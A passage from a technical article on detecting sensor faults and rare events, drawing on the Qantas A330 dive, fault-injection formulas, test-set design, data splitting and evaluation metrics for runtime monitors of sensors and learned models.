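2. For control, they normally used the average of units 1 and 2. They did not use the median because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, and both could be wrong in the same way if it flew slightly sideways.
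3. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they used the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median or limiting how far it could jump.

A spike shorter than a second started the 1.2-second wait but didn't cause the computers to reject the unit. If another spike was present when the wait ended, the computers treated it as real. In the simulation that reproduced the first dive, unit 1 gave 50.6° at that moment and unit 2 gave 2.3°, so the computers used an average of about 26°. The median of all three units would have been close to 2.3°, since the other two were working normally.

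The computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10°. The captain's control stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The filter had a very good record. It stopped almost all the spikes on this flight, and in 2006 the same unit had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path. The ATSB knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours. But the filter could not handle one pattern of spikes, and its record included no sign of this. Substituting the last valid value was sensible, but the design had no safe way to end the substitution. The computers should have confirmed that unit 1 agreed with the others before using it again. The ATSB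 recommends that manufacturers consider the effects of different inputs in each mode of operation, especially during transitions between modes.

Asking a person did not help either, although there were two minutes between the first spikes and the first dive. Switching off unit 1's air data would have prevented the dive, but the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings, none of which included an instruction to do so. Airbus then issued a procedure for this fault. When it occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the faulty source after 28 seconds. How much a human check helps therefore depends heavily on whether the person knows what to look for and what to do about it.

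A missed stall can destroy an aircraft, so the designers had good reason to let the computers act quickly on a high angle of attack. But responding to the false alarm also did harm, so designers also have to weigh the harm a response can do when the reading is wrong.

### From fixed rules to learned systems

Engineers had written both the ozone algorithm and the aircraft's filter as explicit rules, so people could later identify the limits of the ozone profiles and the unchecked value after 1.2 seconds. A neural network usually has no single rule that an investigator could find this way. Because neither case involved a learned system, the two cases also can't show how often a learned monitor would make similar mistakes.

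The lessons that apply to other systems concern the parts outside the detector. The standard ozone profiles served much the same purpose as reference data, and a flag meant only that a reading lay beyond what their makers had prepared for. A trusted second source can fail when it is needed, and switching to a temporary substitute requires a checked procedure for returning to the original sensor. These problems arise whether the score comes from a fixed limit, LOF or a neural network.

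### Keeping the raw data

The ozone team could recalculate its results because the original measurements still existed. It extrapolated from the standard profiles for 200 and 250 DU so that the algorithm could produce lower values. The extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape at some heights, but the resulting maps show the same basic pattern as later maps made with correct profiles.

A monitor should mark a rejected reading and leave the stored value unchanged. The record should include the time, the score, the threshold, the response, the versions of the model and reference data, and any readings from neighbouring sensors. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether a rise in flags came from a change in the environment or from a software update. The readings just before and after each flag are also worth keeping, because the checks for spikes, drift and stuck values depend on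 them.

Storing every reading from a thermometer takes almost no space. A camera that records 30 frames a second at 2 megabytes each produces about 5.2 terabytes a day, which may be too much to keep. If the monitor flags 0.1% of the frames, storing only those takes about 5.2 gigabytes a day. Storing an equal number of randomly chosen unflagged frames would double this but give engineers a chance of finding faults the monitor missed.

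Stored data are of little use if nobody looks at them. Farman complained that the software did not report how much data it had rejected each month. Such a summary is easy to produce. If a monitor normally rejects 0.1% of the readings from a region and one month rejects 70%, someone should investigate, even if each reading alone seems very likely to be a fault.

### When a reviewed input may join the reference data

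Ferreira and colleagues describe a common strategy in industry, which is to store large numbers of frames during operation, label them later and retrain the model on them. The labels can come from people, other sensors or other models. The rule for adding data to the monitor's reference set needs to be stricter than the rule for adding to the training data, because the monitor tends to stop flagging whatever is added to its reference set.

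| Result of the review | Where the input should go |
|---|---|
| Correct reading of a rare but harmless condition | Reference data, once the model handles it well |
| Correct reading of an event that should raise an alarm | Labelled examples of events |
| Fault | Labelled examples of faults |
| Undecided | Archive only |

A correct reading may still be unsuitable as reference data. If an engineer adds readings from a real fire to the reference data because they are accurate, the monitor may fail to flag the next fire, just as it misses faults like those hidden in the original data.

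If the system uses a learned model, the engineer should also consider how well the model handles the flagged input. Suppose a car's monitor flags a rare European traffic sign that the model can't read. The sign is genuine and harmless, but if the engineer adds it to the reference data straight away, the alarm will stop and the model still won't be able to read the sign. The engineer should first retrain the model and test it on other examples of that sign. But retraining can also make a model worse. Ferreira and colleagues mention catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns new classes loses what it knew about old ones, and Tematelewo's wildlife system became worse at recognising known activities after it retrained itself in response to a false alarm.

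Adding reviewed inputs to the calibration set can also distort the threshold. If an engineer adds many harmless inputs that triggered alarms, their high scores raise the threshold, as unlabelled faults would, and the monitor misses more real faults. The calibration set should remain a representative sample of normal operation, with rare conditions appearing about as often as they do in service.

Updating the reference data without review is riskier still. Suppose a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.1 °C a month, and each month the monitor replaces its reference data with the latest readings that raised no alarm. Each new reading then differs from the reference data by only a small part of the total drift, and after five years the thermometer is wrong by 6 °C without ever being flagged. Scoring new readings against a fixed copy of the original reference data as well would expose the drift.

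Reviewers make mistakes, so each label should include the evidence behind it. Someone who reviewed the satellite's ozone readings in the summer of 1984 could reasonably have labelled them faulty because the South Pole station disagreed. If the labels recorded that reason, reviewers could find the readings to check again after the station's retraction.

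## Building a test set of faults and rare events

To test whether a monitor can tell faults from rare events, engineers need three groups of data: normal readings, sensor faults and genuine rare events. Many published tests have only the first two. For example, Roshanski and colleagues added artificial faults to normal drone flights, and Rana and colleagues did the same with normal driving recordings. These tests measure fault detection, but a monitor that labels every unusual input a fault can get a perfect score.

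Suppose an engineer compares two monitors. Monitor A labels every flagged input as a fault, while monitor B tries to separate faults from rare events. The table shows how many inputs each one handles correctly.

| Test group | Correct result | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 normal readings | No alarm | 995 | 990 |
| 100 faults | "Fault" | 98 | 90 |
| 100 rare events | "Event" | 0 | 80 |

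Without the last row, A looks better on both counts. Leaving out the faults would cause the opposite problem, because a monitor that accepted every reading as genuine would then look perfect.

### Injecting faults

Few operators have enough recorded faults for a test, so engineers usually inject artificial ones into good data. In the formulas below, x is the recorded reading, x' is the reading after injection, and t is the time since the fault began.

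| Fault | Formula | What the engineer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | x' = c | The value c |
| Offset | x' = x + b | The error b |
| Drift | x' = x + rt | The rate r at which the error grows |
| Spike | x' = x + s, for one reading | The height s |
| Added noise | x' = x + e | The standard deviation σ of the random error e |

The engineer should apply these formulas before any rounding, scaling or division into windows. If a thermometer reports tenths of a degree and the engineer adds noise to its stored readings, 20.1 might become 20.1374, and a monitor could then find every injected fault by its extra decimal places. Rounding the result to tenths again prevents this. The engineer should also set values beyond the sensor's range to its limit, as the real sensor would.

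Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010), in *Sensor Faults*, made spikes proportional to the reading, with x' = x + fx and f between 1.5 and 10. This works for their chlorophyll measurements, which have a true zero, but for temperatures the size of the spike would depend on the unit. With f = 1.5, a reading of 20 °C becomes 50 °C, but the same reading in Fahrenheit goes from 68 to 170 °F, or about 77 °C. A reading of 0 °C would not change. Adding a spike of fixed height s avoids both problems.

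"50% noise" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that the noise's standard deviation, σ, is half the signal's or that the noise raises the total standard deviation by half. Variances add when the noise is independent of the signal, so noise with half the signal's standard deviation raises the total standard deviation by only 12%. Raising it by half requires a σ of about 1.12 times the signal's standard deviation. A published test should therefore state σ.

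### Size, start and duration

The size of the injected faults can determine whether a method detects them. Sharma and colleagues added noise to 100 successive readings, which covered about 13 minutes. A simple rule on the standard deviation and a method that estimates each reading from other sensors both missed every faulty reading at the lowest noise level and found all of them at the two higher levels.

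A single detection rate for errors of mixed sizes is therefore hard to interpret. If a monitor detects every 5-degree offset and 20% of half-degree offsets, its overall rate is 60% when the two sizes are equally common in the test and 92% when nine in ten are large. It is better to test several sizes, including the smallest error that would matter to the user, and report each one separately. Roshanski and colleagues gave their injected drifts the steepest slope they had observed for each sensor, and their injected jumps the largest size they had observed. Their high detection rate is weak evidence that their method would detect slower drifts.

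For a stuck sensor, the value c at which it sticks matters more than any measure of fault size. A sensor that freezes at its last reading is usually much harder to detect than one that drops to zero or jumps to its maximum. Roshanski and colleagues included all three cases, except zero for sensors that can't return it.

How long a fault lasts can favour one detection method over another. Sharma and colleagues tested a forecasting method that predicts each reading from earlier ones. When it looked one reading ahead, it detected 50% of the readings affected by strong noise that lasted half an hour, but only 9% when the noise lasted six hours. Maintenance records can suggest realistic durations. Without them, a test set should include both brief and long faults.

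Start times should be random and cover different conditions, such as day and night. For drift, the engineer should record both when the fault starts and when the error becomes large enough to matter. Suppose a thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a day and users can tolerate an error of 1 °C. The fault starts on day 0 but is harmless until day 10. A test that counts missed faults from day 0 would penalise a monitor for not flagging errors that users can tolerate.

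### How injected faults differ from real ones

Sharma and colleagues also looked for natural faults in four sets of field data and measured the share of all readings that were faulty.

| Deployment | Quantity | Faulty readings | Main kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 weather stations, six months | Temperature | About 0.01% | Spikes |
| 15 sensor nodes on Great Duck Island, three months | Light | About 0.05% | Spikes |
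| 54 sensor nodes in an Intel laboratory, about five weeks | Temperature | Close to 20% | Noise and stuck values together |
| 9 lake buoys, just over a day | Chlorophyll | 35% at the worst buoy | Noise and stuck values together |

The rates differ by a factor of thousands, so no single share of faults would be realistic for every test. They also count faulty readings rather than failures. Most of the faulty readings in the Intel laboratory came from batteries that ran down at about the same time, so even thousands of them would give a test set little variety.

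Many of the natural faults were large, which makes them easier to detect than the mildest injected ones. But field data are also harder to work with because many readings are missing. About half of the Intel laboratory's readings never reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, each of the 15 nodes lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days, and two of the four methods could not run on that data. A test set made only by injecting faults into complete recordings would leave out this difficulty, so the test data should keep their natural gaps.

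Real faults can also combine several of the formulas. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, collected readings from sensors that were aged, dirty with soil, or damaged by heat. They propose injecting x' = ax + b + e, where a is a gain error that stretches or shrinks the signal. To test this formula, they trained classifiers on injected faults and tried them on real ones. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine on two faulty humidity sensors.

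| Faults in the training data | Degraded sensor | Contaminated sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 61% | 44% |
| Noise only | 61% | 44% |
| Offset only | 70% | 79% |
| Gain only | 79% | 78% |
| Gain, offset and noise | 84% | 83% |
| Real faults | 85% | 85% |

The classifiers trained on drift or noise alone learned nothing useful, since their other scores match those of a classifier that gives every reading the same label. The classifier trained on the combined formula did almost as well as the one trained on real faults.

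This supports combining faults, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Attarha and Förster report results for the fault sizes that worked best, and an engineer without real faults could not have known which sizes those were. On the degraded sensor, a neural network did better when trained with gain and noise (86%) than with all three errors (75%). For temperature, no training set produced an accuracy above 67%, and giving every reading the same label would have scored about 62%. The experiment also measures how useful injected faults are for training, which is only indirect evidence of how realistic they are in a test.

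A good test set includes both injected and natural faults. Injected faults show how detection changes with a fault's size and duration, and even a few natural faults can reveal whether the formulas used to generate the injected ones left out something important.

### Finding rare events

Events are harder to inject than faults because a formula for a fire or a flood has to describe how the world behaves as well as how one sensor responds. There are three main ways to obtain event data.

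The most direct way to get rare events for the test set is to hold out whole recorded events. If a river gauge has recorded twelve floods, the engineer can exclude four of them from all training and tuning, each from the first rise to the return to normal. These readings include the noise and gaps of the actual sensor. But recorded events are usually few, and the operator may have noticed only the largest floods. An event that destroyed its sensor may have left no complete recording.

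Archives with confirmed causes can add more test cases. A fire service's log, for example, can show independently of the thermometer that a high temperature came from a fire. However, its times and places may be imprecise. The log might record when someone called, which could be twenty minutes after the heat reached the sensor or an hour before. It will also lack small fires that nobody reported, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a high reading was false.

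Simulation can produce as many events as the engineer wants, with exact start times, including events too dangerous to stage. But like Klymenko's simulated tank, a simulation contains only what its designer thought of. A simulated fire might heat the air correctly but leave out the smoke that also covers the camera. A staged event, such as a heater placed near a thermometer, is a useful compromise because the real sensor responds to real heat, though a heater won't reproduce the spread of a forest fire.

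### Labels that favour one method

A test also needs a reliable record of which readings were faults and which were events. Bruijn, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmark Datasets for Fault Detection and Classification in Sensor Data*, point out that researchers usually label their own data and rarely share the labels. Different labelling methods produce different results, so two studies of the same detector can disagree even when they use the same raw recordings.

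The worst case is when a method under test, or one much like it, helped to make the labels. Sharma and colleagues had no independent record of faults at the 64 weather stations. They labelled spikes using visual inspection and a rule that flags a large change between successive readings, then graded the other methods against those labels. The one-step forecasting method did best, finding about 97% of the labelled spikes. In the earlier tests with injected spikes, the forecasting methods raised far more false alarms than the others.

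The labels may explain part of this change. A one-step forecast relies heavily on the previous reading, so it tends to react to the same sudden changes as the rule. The injected tests also used different data for the forecasting method than for the others, which is another possible explanation. If a method found a real fault that both the rule and the inspectors had missed, the test would have counted the detection as a false alarm.

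The Kenyan rain gauge data that Tematelewo used have a milder form of this problem. They had already gone through quality checks that included the mixture model, one of the methods in the comparison. The study removed the flagged readings that network managers had confirmed as faulty, and this confirmation makes those fault labels more trustworthy. But any real blockage that the checks missed would still be in the "good" data. If another method detected it, that would count as a false alarm, while the mixture model would probably not be penalized for missing it.

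An independent reference instrument is usually a better source of labels. Attarha and Förster checked their healthy sensors against a reference device and based their labels on the accuracy stated in each sensor's datasheet, such as ±2 degrees for temperature. If there is no reference, two people can label the data separately without seeing any monitor's output. Readings they disagree on should go into an "undetermined" group, because forcing a label on them would make the test look more certain than it is.

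### Faults during events

If all the faults occur in quiet periods, a monitor can do well by treating calm surroundings as a sign of a fault. It may then fail when a sensor breaks during a storm. A test should therefore cover four situations:

| | Healthy sensor | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | Normal data | Ordinary fault test |
| Rare event | Ordinary event test | Fault during an event |

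The engineer can fill the last cell by injecting faults into recorded events. Suppose five gauges recorded a flood. In one copy of the recording, the engineer freezes gauge 3 at its last value just before the water rises. The monitor should report a flood and a fault in gauge 3 for this copy, and a flood with five healthy gauges for the untouched copy. Comparing its outputs for the two copies shows whether it responds to the fault itself or only to the unusual conditions.

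Conditions can change how hard a fault is to detect. A stuck gauge is easier to detect when the others rise by a metre than on a calm day, when all five barely move. A 5 cm offset is harder to detect during the flood, because waves may move the readings by more than that. Each input therefore needs two labels, one for the sensor and one for the event.

### Splitting the data

A test is too easy if it contains near copies of the training data, such as readings taken just before or after the training readings, or other versions of the same recording. Roshanski and colleagues made 90 files with faults, three from each of 30 flights. They avoided the problem by never splitting a flight's files between training and testing, and used 20 flights for training and 10 for testing in each round.

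Rana and colleagues likewise split their data by sequence. They had 302 driving sequences, containing about 343,000 frames, and used half for fitting the monitor, 10% for calibration, 10% for studying its settings and 30% for the final test. The final test therefore had about 90 separate sequences, which is a better measure of its size than its roughly 100,000 frames.

How to split the data depends on where the monitor will work:

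- A split by time, such as training on one year and testing on the next, shows how the monitor copes with new weather at a known site. A gap between the two periods, longer than the longest event, keeps one storm from falling on both sides.
- A split by site shows whether the monitor will work in a new place.
- A split by device shows whether it will work after a technician replaces the sensor.

Lunardi and colleagues criticise tests that take familiar and unfamiliar classes from the same data set, because these assume identical sensing conditions and underrepresent real changes between environments. Splitting the data by device also prevents a classifier from scoring well just by recognising which device produced a reading. This could happen if a classifier were trained and tested on a pair of sensors like the one in one of Attarha and Förster's experiments, where one sensor was old and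 degraded and the other was new.

Splitting the data in only one way, such as by station, may not be enough, because a storm that crosses ten weather stations will appear in both the training and test sets. The engineer could instead train on seven stations in the first year and test on the other three in the second. This uses only half of the data, 35% for training and 15% for testing, but the result is much closer to what would happen at a new station.

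Engineers should split the recordings into training and test sets before injecting faults, so that all altered copies of a recording stay in the same set. They should also fix the fault sizes and monitor settings before the final test. An engineer who tries twenty thresholds on the test data and reports the best is in effect using the test data for training.

### Public data sets

Public datasets that label both sensor faults and real events appear to be scarce. A close match is Institute Industrial IT's *Sensor Defect Detection Datasets with Configuration* (2016), which has two recordings from a demonstration store for hazardous materials. In the first, one temperature sensor gives wrong values during normal operation. In the second, one sensor is defective while fluid is leaking inside the store. The recordings are a good model for a larger test because they include a fault during an event,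 but two defective sensors and one leak are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Other public datasets provide part of what such a test set needs. *Data for Fault Diagnosis in Adaptive Buildings* contains measurements from a high-rise demonstrator building. Its training data are normal, and its test data include labelled faults made by altering individual signals. An engineer would have to add genuine rare events to test whether a monitor can tell them from faults.

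*Building fault detection data to aid diagnostic algorithm creation and performance testing*, by Granderson, Lin and colleagues, provides public data with confirmed operational faults in buildings. Equipment failures that the sensors measure correctly count as events, so anyone using such data for a three-group test should first sort the cases by whether the sensor readings were correct.

### How many events are enough

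Suppose a monitor correctly identifies all 20 events in a test. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the monitor gets each event wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it has a probability of (1 − p)²⁰ of making no mistakes. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

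A monitor that misclassifies one event in seven would therefore have about a 5% chance of passing the test without a mistake. If it made one mistake in the 20 events, the upper limit would rise to about 22%.

| Events tested, with no mistakes | Highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 events, dividing 3 by the number of events gives nearly the same limit. Institute Industrial IT's recordings contain only one leak, so the first row applies to them. A monitor that recognised that leak could still be wrong about almost every other leak.

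The same calculation applies to normal data. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and its monitor should raise at most five false alarms a day. To show that the monitor meets this limit, an engineer would need about 52,000 independent normal readings without a false alarm. The sensor produces that many in about 14 hours, but successive readings are far from independent, so the test needs to run for much longer.

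Events also have to be independent. A thousand windows from one flood count as one event, even if they come from ten gauges. At a site with two floods a year, collecting 59 takes about 30 years. Ten such sites could provide them in about three years, but only if they rarely flood in the same storm. Simulating floods would be faster, but the 5% limit would then apply only to floods like the simulated ones.

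## Measuring the monitor

An engineer tests a monitor on normal readings, faults and events, then summarises the results in a few numbers. The usual measures count both faults and events as abnormal, so good performance on faults can hide missed events.

### The usual detection measures

Three measures are especially common:

- **Area under the ROC curve (AUROC).** The ROC curve plots the share of abnormal inputs flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is chance.
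- **False positive rate at 95% detection.** The engineer lowers the threshold until the monitor flags 95% of the abnormal inputs, then measures the share of normal inputs it flags. Ferreira and colleagues list a reversed version, the share of abnormal inputs flagged when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. The two figures are not interchangeable.
- **Precision.** This is the share of flagged inputs that really are abnormal.

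Suppose the abnormal inputs in a test are 950 faults and 50 events. A detector scores every fault above every normal reading but scores events no differently from normal readings. Its AUROC is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50%, or 97.5%. With the threshold just below the lowest fault score, it flags every fault and no normal readings, but misses every event. It still detects 95% of the abnormal inputs, with a false positive rate of zero and a precision of 100%.

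Reporting each measure separately for faults and events would reveal this. But AUROC would still include thresholds no operator would use. For example, the camera monitor that Rana and colleagues tested ranked the most severe blank areas almost perfectly but missed nearly all of them at its stricter threshold.

### Three causes and three verdicts

None of these measures shows whether the monitor correctly sorts its alarms into faults and events. Checking that requires a three-by-three table, with the true cause in the rows and the monitor's verdict in the columns. The next table combines two of these, for invented monitors C and D. The test set has 10,000 normal inputs, 100 faults and 100 events, each from a separate episode. Both monitors flag the same inputs, so they share the "no alarm" column.

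| True cause | No alarm (both) | C: "fault" | C: "event" | D: "fault" | D: "event" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,900 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Fault | 10 | 88 | 2 | 55 | 35 |
| Event | 10 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 85 |

Both monitors flag 1% of normal inputs and 90% of abnormal ones, with a precision of 180/280, or 64%. The differences appear only in the verdicts:

| Measure | Monitor C | Monitor D |
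|---|---|---|
| Flagged faults and events sorted correctly | 82% | 78% |
| Events dismissed as faults | 30% | 5% |
| Faults accepted as events | 2% | 35% |
| Total cost on the test set | 4,160 | 2,025 |

As in the earlier example, ignoring an event costs 100 and acting on a false reading costs 5. Monitor C ignores 40 events, including the 10 it never flagged, which costs 4,000. It also accepts 12 faulty readings, as normal or as events, and calls 20 normal readings events, which adds 160 for a total of 4,160. Monitor D ignores 15 events, accepts 45 faulty readings and calls 60 normal readings events, for a total of 2,025.

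Monitor C sorts more inputs correctly, but its total penalty is about twice as high because most of its mistakes are ignored events, which carry the larger penalty. If the penalty for ignoring an event were below about 15, C would have the lower total. Sorting accuracy alone doesn't show that the comparison depends on this penalty.

### How rarity lowers precision

Faults and events are much more common in the test set than in real service. This doesn't affect the share of events dismissed or the share of faults accepted, because the first is calculated only over true events and the second only over true faults. Precision and total cost do depend on the mix.

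*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) writes precision in terms of how common anomalies are. In slightly different notation,

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)),

where π is the share of inputs that are abnormal, R is the share of abnormal inputs flagged and F is the share of normal inputs flagged. With R = 90% and F = 1%, as for both monitors, precision falls as follows:

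| Share of inputs that are abnormal | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1.96%, as in the test set | 64% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under a precision-recall curve to AUROC when the numbers of normal and abnormal inputs differ greatly. That area indicates how the monitor will perform in service only if the test has a realistic share of abnormal inputs, or if the engineer recalculates precision for a realistic share.

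"Event" verdicts are affected most. Suppose a million inputs in service include 990 faults and 10 events. At the rates above, D would issue about 6,350 "event" verdicts, of which 8.5 on average would be right, or one in 750. About one in 340 of C's would be right. Most of the wrong verdicts come from normal readings, so a higher threshold would help. But even if neither monitor flagged any normal readings, only 2.4% of D's "event" verdicts would be right, compared with 23% of C's, because D labels so many of the 990 faults as events.

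The order of the costs is also the reverse of that on the test set. For the same million inputs, C would cost about 10,980 and D about 32,350. A system with no monitor, which passed every reading as normal, would cost only 5,950. At this threshold both monitors do more harm than good, although on the test set both cost far less than having no monitor.

Suppose, optimistically, that a higher threshold cut the false positives on normal readings by a factor of 100 and changed nothing else. The costs would fall to about 1,090 for C and 2,680 for D, and both monitors would be worth having. D would become the better choice if ignoring an event cost more than about 730. The engineer therefore needs estimates of how often faults and events occur in service before comparing total costs. The estimates for events will be poor, so the engineer should try several values.

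### Judging a monitor by the model's mistakes

All these measures test whether the monitor is right about the input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and three colleagues argue that a runtime monitor should instead catch the model's wrong outputs. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. The monitor should then accept an unfamiliar image that the model classifies correctly and reject a familiar image that the model misclassifies.

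They also think "out of distribution" is too vague to serve as a test label. When they brightened test photographs step by step, one of the milder settings reduced a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier still got more than 80% of the images right. It isn't clear whether those images are out of distribution, but we can check whether the classifier got each one right.

The experiments used three standard sets of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three of images from new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three of images altered by an attacker to fool the classifier. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

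The first experiment used a simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector. Because the source of each image was known, the detector could reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. In the scenarios with new classes, it still caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. It caught an even smaller share with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier got right.

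The 93% depends on the mix of images and would probably be lower in deployment. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of which it must get wrong. A perfect detector of new classes would catch 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 images from new classes, it would catch 100 of 600, or 17%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios, once by how well they found unfamiliar images and once by how well they found errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the network's internal values for the training data, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose by out-of-distribution results could therefore have passed it over. For five of the monitors, they used the threshold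 that gave the best results on the test data, so the absolute scores are probably optimistic.

Their advice to drop misclassified examples when fitting a monitor had a smaller effect. With this change, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, while precision stayed at 68%.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly cites recent studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at finding a model's failures. Conversely, Li and colleagues criticise detectors that treat a model's uncertainty as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. A classifier can also be unsure about an ordinary image, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, since a deployed system gets both.

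### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

An error by the model may not endanger the whole system either. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. A small neural network steers the cart. The system counts as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole leans less than 12 degrees and the cart stays close to the centre.

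The cart-pole experiment varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, with 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the cart moved very differently from anything in training, but the pole stayed up. The controller handled changes in mass well but did worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths. A detector of unfamiliar motion would have raised alarms in both the harmless and the dangerous settings.

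Lin and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts danger directly. In one test, a small simulated racing car steered down hallways using 21 laser distance readings. The monitor predicted the car's path five steps ahead and raised an alarm if the car might come within 0.3 metres of a wall. It widened its safety margin when recent predictions had been wrong, and the researchers retrained it on paths it had predicted badly. They then introduced sensor faults by removing some of the laser readings or adding noise.

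With five readings missing, the monitor caught 94% of the safety violations and gave 4.75 steps of warning on average. A version with no margin and no retraining caught 48% and gave 2.91 steps. The full monitor also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 76% compared with 100% for the simpler version. It had exact data on the car's position and the walls, so the faults disturbed the controller but not the monitor. Real monitors often don't have a separate, perfect source of information.

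### Failures on familiar images

The gap between unfamiliarity and failure was even larger in a study of pedestrian detection. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when an object detector would miss at least one person in a photograph. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model and rejects the image if they don't match.

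On 2,693 ordinary photographs, its AUROC for separating images with a missed person from the rest was 92.9%. Three out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than chance. One of them was nearest-neighbour distance, a close relative of LOF. These low scores are not very surprising, because a detector can miss a small or partly hidden person in a familiar kind of photograph.

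With no monitor, the object detector found 64.3% of the people. At a 5% false alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in images the new monitor accepted, compared with 65.1% to 65.5% for the three out-of-distribution methods. The percentages with monitoring leave out people in rejected images, so the system still needs a safe response to a rejection.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Their monitor was trained on images labelled with the detector's mistakes, while the out-of-distribution methods used only images without mistakes. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels and the same two sets of features reached 83.7%. Most of the monitor's advantage therefore seems to come from the labels and the combined features, and little from how the monitor compares those features.

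The advantage was also much smaller on unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The share of people found was 29.1% with no monitor, 34.2% with the paper's monitor and 32.8% with nearest-neighbour distance. On sketches and handmade objects, nearest-neighbour distance did better than the paper's monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results table supports that figure only for ordinary ones.

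### Correct outputs from faulty readings

Judging a monitor only by wrong outputs overlooks sensor faults that leave the output correct by luck. Suppose a controller turns on the cooling whenever a room is above 25 °C, which happens 5% of the time. If its thermometer sticks at 20.1 °C, the cooling stays off, which is the right decision 95% of the time.

If an alarm counted as correct only when the controller made a wrong decision, a monitor that flagged this fault immediately and kept flagging it would have a precision of 5%. A monitor that did not flag the fault until the room overheated would have much higher precision. But the fault is just as serious on cool days, because the controller no longer responds to the room.

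This objection is strong for lasting faults but weaker for brief ones. If a single blurred frame still leads to the right braking decision, and the next frame is clear, rejecting the blurred frame gains nothing. An event can also matter when the model's output is correct. For example, the operator still needs to hear about a fire even if the model classifies the smoke correctly.

Each test input should therefore have three labels: whether the sensor was faulty, whether an event was under way, and whether the model's output was right. The engineer can use the first two to build the three-by-three table and the third to count the wrong outputs the monitor missed.

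Some wrong outputs hardly matter. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change what the car does. They describe tests that replay the same simulated drives with and without the monitor. Suppose 1,000 drives result in 20 crashes without the monitor, and 6 crashes and 15 needless stops with it. The safety gain is the 14 crashes avoided, the residual hazard is the 6 that remain, and the loss of availability is the 15 stops. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a study in which such simulations revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

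### Alarms over time

Because faults and events persist over time, scoring each reading or day separately can rank the worse monitor higher. Suppose a rain gauge is blocked for 100 days. One monitor flags it only on day 2, detecting 1% of the faulty days. Another flags it every day from day 51 onwards, detecting 50%. But the first monitor would get a technician to the gauge 49 days sooner.

Tematelewo rejects day-by-day accuracy for this reason and scores each station by its first alarm. If a blocked gauge never raises an alarm, its delay runs from the start of the blockage to the end of the year. This keeps missed blockages in the average but makes the average depend on when they began. A missed blockage that starts in January counts as a delay of nearly a year, while one that starts in December counts as a month at most.

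An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve shows the trade-off between false alarms and delay. For each threshold, the engineer computes the false alarm rate and the average delay and plots them as one point.

The table gives some of Tematelewo's results with 5% of the gauges blocked and 5% of blockages missed. Each entry is the lowest share of alarms that were false at a given average delay, and "none" means that no setting achieved that delay.

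| Average delay | Oklahoma, median filter | Oklahoma, kernel regression | Oklahoma, mixture model | Kenya, median filter | Kenya, kernel regression | Kenya, mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 65% | 50% | 15% | 97% | 78% | none |
| 30 days | 22% | 3% | 0% | 87% | 45% | 15% |
| 60 days | 3% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 15% | 7% |

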